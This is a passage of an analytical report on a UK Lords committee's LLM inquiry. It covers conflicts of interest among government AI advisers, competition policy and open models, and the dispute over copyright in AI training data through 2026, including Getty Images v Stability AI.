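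The committee did not identify any British rule, standard or decision that a company had turned to its own advantage. Companies had few opportunities to do so, because in early 2024 the UK had no binding rules specifically for LLM developers. They might instead have influenced what ministers worried about. Critics argued that a narrow focus on catastrophe, often promoted by people who had built the models, was drawing attention away from copyright, bias and reliability. The government's turn towards safety in 2023 fits both that theory and sincere concern. Academics such as Professor Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, also thought existing safety methods were ineffective. The committee had shown a risk of capture, which was enough to justify inexpensive precautions.

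### Ian Hogarth's investments

Outside experts also bring conflicts of interest. The committee gave the example of Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies. When DSIT announced his appointment in June 2023, it said he had agreed to measures including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

In September, Stowell asked Hogarth about his investments. He said that he had gone through each one with Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary and most senior official. He added that there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares. Stowell suggested that publishing the arrangements would protect him. Hogarth welcomed scrutiny, but said that the companies' commercial interests were a reason not to publish until the process was finished.

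Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and she would not publish it. She summarised the process, offered a meeting and said that the department, four months after the appointment, was still "putting in place appropriate mitigations" for each holding. At Camrose's hearing Stowell mentioned her continuing discussions with Munby but did not ask Camrose to account for the matter. She wrote to Munby again two days later.

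In its report, the committee said there was "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy. Members had also spoken privately to Munby and were reassured by how seriously the government took the issue. They objected that ministers had set no deadline for publicly confirming that the measures were complete, and had published too little about them. They thought that even a mistaken belief that officials had conflicts of interest could damage confidence in the government's work.

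DSIT published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) on 18 October, 16 months after he started. The version updated the following February lists his investments directly within the taskforce's scope as Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold his shares in the first three, and in Faculty, an AI company outside the taskforce's scope. He had arranged to receive no personal gain from the Stability AI shares. The sales used June 2023 prices, so he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. He also agreed not to take part in procurement decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, or to share confidential information with outside interests. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, but withdrew from its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope.

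These were demanding terms, and earlier publication would have helped both Hogarth and the public. Brooks had appeared beside him at the September hearing and welcomed his appointment on behalf of Stability AI. Nothing indicates that the shareholding affected either man's evidence, but the government had not then published a list that would have let listeners judge for themselves.

A similar dispute followed over Matt Clifford, who became the prime minister's AI opportunities adviser in January 2025. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* also lists him as a member of the institute's advisory board from November 2023. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* reported that his public register left out AI interests, including some he controlled through his company Entrepreneur First. DSIT replied that he had declared all relevant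 interests to the department "in full" and was selling those within the scope of his duties. If so, the public still could not see everything he had declared.

### The recommendations and the government's replies

The committee wanted ministers to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy. Brooks had asked for "open innovation and competition" to have that status. The committee adopted the part about competition and said that it did not mean backing open models over closed ones. It also recommended that the government:

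- avoid stifling developers of low-risk open models
- work with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, to keep the market under close review
- strengthen safeguards against capture in DSIT and the regulators
- publish outline information about how people in prominent AI posts are managing conflicts, and confirm within six months of appointment that the measures are complete

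As safeguards, it suggested measuring how new policies and standards would affect competition, giving officials more technical training and publishing draft standards for consultation. It also suggested "red teaming", in which a group attacks a proposal as an opponent would, and other outside criticism.

In the formal response of April 2024, Donelan agreed that open models would help competition and innovation. She promised that any rules for highly capable models would be "nuanced, targeted" and would try to limit harm to valuable open-source work. She said that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare their interests. She did not commit to red teaming or outside criticism of policy, or to a six-month deadline.

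In her letter to Donelan of 2 May, Stowell welcomed the assurance on open models but was disappointed by the lack of stronger safeguards, which she wrote needed to "go beyond declaring interests". A register of interests can list an adviser's shares in a developer without showing that all the advisers hold the same assumptions. She repeated that the government should make competition an explicit aim and build it into the design and review of new policies and standards.

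Donelan answered on 16 May that promoting competition was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation. This met only part of Stowell's request, because the plan covered digital markets in general and she wanted a check on each new AI policy. Donelan also said that ministers would consider the effect on competition before legislating. On regulatory capture, she argued that DSIT had brought technical experts into government "without compromising our impartiality". Officials who can test a model themselves depend less on its developer's word, but Donelan also said that many of the new experts came from leading AI companies, so recruitment alone could not protect the department from groupthink.

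### Competition policy and open models since 2024

In May 2024 Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which the government had already proposed. From January 2025 the Act gave the CMA new powers over firms with substantial and entrenched market power. The CMA (2023) had told the committee that it wanted to think ahead "rather than waiting for problems to emerge", a more active stance than Camrose took on open models. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the regulator to set rules for Google's conduct in that market. The designation covered AI-generated answers in search results but not Google's Gemini assistant. These powers apply to dominant companies and do not govern how officials take advice when they write AI policy.

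Stowell raised competition and regulatory capture again when she opened the House of Lords debate in November 2024. She expected most of the benefits of AI to come from companies that build products on large models, and feared that the models' owners could "throttle" them. She was pleased that DSIT had published the interests of senior figures, but objected to the Labour Secretary of State's suggestion that governments should treat technology companies like nation states. She asked for an assurance that ministers would deter bad behaviour by these companies, "not defer to it". Replying for the government, Vallance said that innovation required fair and open competition and cited the new Act. He did not answer the point about nation states or promise new safeguards against capture.

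The committee had addressed those safeguards to DSIT, which Burnham abolished in 2026. In its statement to Parliament, quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, the government called the department's functions "vital engines of growth". Kanishka Narayan became the UK's first dedicated minister of state for AI on 20 July. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* reports that he works jointly from the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and associates him with AI growth, capability and adoption. A minister with that brief has good reason to stay close to the industry, so outside criticism of draft policy becomes more useful.

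British law has not settled the question about open models that Camrose was trying to answer. The UK has no law on frontier AI safety, so no statute sets a level of capability above which a developer must keep a model's weights private, and none exempts the low-risk open models that the committee wanted to protect.

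## Copyright and AI training data

At Q142 Baroness Healy of Primrose Hill asked Camrose for the government's legal position on a dispute between AI developers and publishers. Developers believed they could lawfully train LLMs on copyrighted works without permission, while publishers believed this was infringement on a massive scale.

### How copyright applies to training

To train an LLM, a developer usually downloads a vast amount of text, stores it, removes duplicates and poor material, and breaks the rest into short units called tokens, which the model handles as numbers. Downloading and storing a work both involve copying it. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work needs permission from the rightsholder (the person or firm that owns the copyright) unless an exception applies. Copyright protects an author's way of expressing something but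 not the underlying facts and ideas. A journalist can repeat the facts in another journalist's news story, for example, but cannot copy its wording.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two exceptions to copyright that are relevant to AI training. One covers certain temporary copies, and the other covers text and data mining (the computer analysis of large bodies of material) for non-commercial research only. A company building a commercial LLM in the UK therefore cannot rely on the mining exception, and experts disagree about whether the exception for temporary copies helps it.

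In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright and patents, proposed allowing text and data mining for any purpose, including commercial use. The Lords committee objected that this would undercut businesses in the creative industries, a £108 billion sector that relied on copyright. In April 2023 the government confirmed it would no longer pursue a broad copyright exception. It set up a working group of developers and rightsholders, led by the IPO, to write a voluntary code of practice instead.

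### The voluntary code and training abroad

Camrose told Healy that it was difficult to give "an overarching answer" on the law because the issue arose in so many contexts. He said the best outcome would be a voluntary agreement that recognised the needs of both sides. The working group was developing principles, which it would then turn into a code.

Camrose had hoped to have the code by the end of 2023, but said that participants on both sides had asked the government not to go ahead until they had finished debating the issues. The government had already missed its original target of summer 2023 and would now miss this one too. Camrose promised not to let the talks become "an endless talking shop". If they failed, he would consider other means, possibly including legislation.

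Camrose was reluctant to legislate because he feared that companies would respond to strict British rules by training their models in other countries. Baroness Harding pointed out that people could have made the same argument about any other form of copyright infringement. She said that in all other areas "you need law that is black and white", and asked why voluntary agreements were best for LLMs.

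Camrose accepted this in principle as "an absolutely fair point", but saw two differences. AI could copy works many millions of times faster than earlier infringers, and someone who intended to infringe copyright could more easily do so in another jurisdiction.

The speed of copying is, if anything, a reason for clearer law, since rightsholders can lose more before anyone reaches an agreement. The point about jurisdiction is stronger, because the law of the country where the copying happens normally applies. But a voluntary code has the same weakness, since a developer willing to move abroad to avoid a law can also refuse to sign a code. At best, companies that had helped write the rules might have had less reason to leave. The risk Camrose described also already existed, because British law did not allow commercial text and data mining without permission.

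### Camrose's account of the law

At Q143 Lord Foster of Bath asked Camrose how he understood the current law, and whether developers should pay for the data they used. Camrose replied that copying a protected work is generally an infringement unless the owner has given permission or an exception applies. He added that the answer could vary with the model, because copyright does not protect the information within a work. The government was therefore waiting for the courts to interpret the law. He did not say directly whether developers should pay, though he had told Healy that creators should be able to expect "reasonable reward".

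Stowell asked for a formal statement of how the government interpreted the law. Camrose first thought she was asking for legislation, and when she corrected him, he was unwilling to commit to a statement. He said the uses of copyrighted works were so varied that a statement about one might not apply to another. That variety is a reason to make the statement detailed, since the government could have dealt separately with downloading works, storing them, training on them and distributing the finished model.

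Camrose was more open to transparency. Healy asked whether he would support requirements that let rightsholders check if a dataset included their work, perhaps through an independent auditor. Camrose said he "would certainly consider looking at that one", and suggested that invisible watermarks might be part of the solution. A developer could identify a picture's owner from a watermark, but the owner would still need the developer's records to find out whether the picture had been copied.

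Foster returned to transparency at Q144. He argued that insisting on it would give people more confidence in LLMs, whose safety and usefulness depend on the quality of their training data. Camrose thought the premise was "well made" but wanted to see how existing guidance worked in practice before putting any requirement into law.

### Whether the government was waiting for the courts

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wrote in paragraph 242 of its report that it was disappointed that the government "could not articulate its current legal understanding". The committee quoted Camrose's remark about waiting for the courts.

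Camrose did say this, but the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript also records a later exchange that the committee left out. Baroness Featherstone told him that owners of intellectual property could not wait for the cases to finish. Camrose agreed, saying he "did not want to give the impression that we were waiting" on their outcome and that the government was pushing hard for a voluntary agreement.

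The committee also misquoted Camrose's reason for refusing a formal statement. It reported that he worried about committing "because of the uses and the context" of the possible infringements. The word "of" after "because" is not in the transcript, and the quotation stops before his reason, which was that the uses and contexts "are so wide" that a single statement might not fit them all.

Camrose was waiting for judges to interpret the law but seeking an agreement in the meantime, so his remarks about the courts are compatible. The committee's criticism of his legal position still holds, because he gave only the general rule and added nothing to it in his reply to Featherstone. The committee's warning in paragraph 246 that the government "cannot sit on its hands for the next decade" was less fair to his evidence, since talks were under way and the committee called them "welcome and valuable".

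However, a developer that believed it needed no licence had little reason to agree to pay for one. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, told the committee that the talks would fail unless the government and technology firms explicitly acknowledged how copyright law applied.

### The evidence from publishers and developers

Conway argued that developers infringed copyright when they collected, stored and handled text. He said some models' output clearly showed that their developers had used pirated books from the Books3 database. Dr Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property specialist at Brunel University London, pointed out that the 1988 Act covers storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". She thought the exceptions for temporary copies were too narrow to apply to LLMs.

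OpenAI told the committee that "copyright law does not forbid training". Microsoft argued that mining publicly available works that a developer had accessed legally was not infringement and should not require a licence. It said that copyright does not extend to ideas, and that everyone should have the right to read, learn from and understand a work, including by using technology. Bosher found the comparison with reading misleading, because a person reads a book out of interest, while a company trains an LLM for commercial purposes.

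Conway and Bosher focused on the copies developers make during training, while Microsoft argued mainly about what a model learns from them. A finished model may hold only statistical patterns even though its developer copied millions of books to produce it. The rightsholders had the better case, on the wording of the Act, about copying done in the UK for commercial training, but their case against the finished model was weaker.

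OpenAI said it was "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". Developers' need for the material does not show that they are entitled to it free of charge. The Financial Times said developers had chosen not to use legal routes to its content. But licensing on the scale that LLMs require is difficult, and the IP Federation told the committee that it was "not feasible for large scale AI". The Copyright Licensing Agency disagreed, saying that collective licences, under which one body grants rights on behalf of many owners, already offered a practical system.

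Witnesses also disagreed about whether developers should need permission to use a work (an opt-in system) or could use it until its owner objected (an opt-out system). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Stability AI favoured opt-outs. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, said this amounted to asking for forgiveness later. Publishers' Licensing Services added that an objection might come too late, because a model cannot easily unlearn a work. DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, said publishers could not always tell whether a web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, was gathering text for AI training or for a search engine. If they blocked it, they might lose the readers who found them through search.

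### What the committee recommended

The committee sided with rightsholders on the principle. It said that LLMs might offer immense value to society, but that it was not fair for technology firms to make vast profits from other people's work without permission or payment. It recommended that:

- the government publish its view on whether copyright law protected rightsholders sufficiently, with options for new legislation if it found major uncertainty
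- ministers set out options and prepare to resolve the dispute definitively, by legislation if necessary, if the IPO talks had not succeeded by spring 2024
- the code let creators exercise their rights fully, under either an opt-in or an opt-out system, and give them a way to check training data
- developers disclose whether their crawlers were collecting data for AI training
- the government work with licensing agencies and data owners to create large, high-quality datasets, and use its own purchasing to encourage good practice

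Of these, letting rightsholders check training data would have done most to help them use their existing rights. A rightsholder who cannot find out whether a developer copied a work has little basis for a claim or a negotiation. Google DeepMind said such a scheme would be technically "challenging". PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, replied that developers had designed the product and should have built in record-keeping from the start.

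The committee did not choose between opt-in and opt-out, and so left the most contested question to the IPO's working group.

### The end of the code

On 6 February 2024, four days after the committee reported, the government abandoned the code because the working group could not agree on it. The committee had expected the code to settle how creators would exercise their rights and check training data, so the government now needed another way to settle both.

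The government's formal response did not include the legal view the committee wanted. Stowell wrote to Donelan on 2 May that the government's record on copyright was "inadequate and deteriorating". This was harsh but largely fair, because since Camrose's hearing the government had lost its preferred solution and had not replaced it with legislation or a clear legal position.

In her reply of 16 May, Donelan wrote that it was "not the Government's role to comment on legal cases". The committee had asked whether the law was adequate, which ministers could have answered without discussing particular cases. She accepted that the solution might require legal clarification as well as new technology. She had also agreed with her American counterpart to discuss how AI companies could tell rightsholders more about the works they used. She gave no date for a decision.

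### The opt-out proposal and the 2025 Act

The new Labour government opened a consultation on 17 December 2024. It set out four options:

- leave the law as it was
- strengthen copyright so that developers needed a licence in all cases
- create a broad exception for data mining
- create an exception from which rightsholders could opt out, along with transparency measures

Ministers preferred the last option, which would have revived much of the 2022 plan but added a right to object and more information about training data.

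The government received 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected its preferred option. The number alone is a poor measure of opinion, since many people used template letters and most responses came from the creative side. The objections of some AI companies and researchers, whom the proposal was supposed to attract, are more revealing. They said the opt-out would leave the UK with tighter rules than other countries, and so would not make it a competitive place to train models.

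Copyright also became a major subject of debate while Parliament was considering the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Wilkins (2026) explained in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* that the Act required the government to report on the use of copyright works in AI development within nine months of 19 June 2025. The government also had to publish an economic impact assessment and, before that, a statement of progress, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published as *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. These duties did not change the rules on training.

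### Getty Images v Stability AI

At the hearing, Camrose singled out one court case, Getty's claim against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty originally claimed, among other things, that Stability AI had infringed copyright by copying Getty's photographs to train the model. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK, and it abandoned that claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

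The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy". If it was, Stability AI could be liable for importing or dealing with it in the UK, provided the company knew or had reason to believe that it was infringing. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights were the product of patterns learned in training.

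The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025). She called the point under appeal new and important, and said reasonable lawyers might differ on it. She also required the court's order to record that Getty had abandoned its training claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

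The committee had warned in paragraph 243 that courts might decide cases on narrow grounds, and they later did. Nearly two years after Camrose spoke of waiting for the courts, the High Court had still not decided whether training a commercial model on protected works in the UK infringes copyright.

The case also supports Camrose's concern about jurisdiction, since Getty's training claim failed for lack of evidence that the model was trained in the UK. A successful appeal would weaken that concern, because a developer that trained a model abroad could still be liable for bringing it into the UK.

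### The government's position in 2026

In March 2026 the committee published a separate report on AI and the creative industries, and this time it took a side on opt-outs. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) describes, the committee urged the government to rule out a commercial mining exception with an opt-out and to put licensing first. It also wanted developers to disclose more about their training data than the high-level summaries the EU requires.

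The government published its own report on 18 March, the last day the Act allowed. The exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", but ministers did not choose another option. They would not change copyright law until they were confident that reform would help both the economy and the public. In the meantime they would gather more evidence, leave the licensing market alone and work with industry on best practice for transparency.

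The UK Government also acknowledged that it did not know to what extent copyright reform would attract significant AI investment to the UK. This uncertainty weakens the economic case for a broad exception, which depends on attracting developers who would otherwise train elsewhere. It also weakens Camrose's argument against stricter rules, though less directly. Companies have other reasons for choosing a location, and the law abroad is unsettled too. More than 70 copyright cases involving AI had reportedly begun in the United States, where many developers rely on a "fair use" defence.

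Much of the training that does happen in the UK is done by start-ups and researchers adapting models built abroad. They cannot avoid British copyright law as easily as a large American developer can, so continuing uncertainty about the law affects them as well as authors and publishers.

Camrose had been willing to consider transparency in 2023, and the government was still considering it in the summer of 2026. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, gathered more than 10,000 signatures and called for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade replied on 27 August that it was examining what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. It did not rule out a statutory duty, but said any requirement would have to be "workable and proportionate".

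After the reorganisation of departments in 2026, it was no longer clear who was responsible for AI and copyright. On 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, to ask which minister and department now led on the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control the use of their work online, and requested answers by 30 October.
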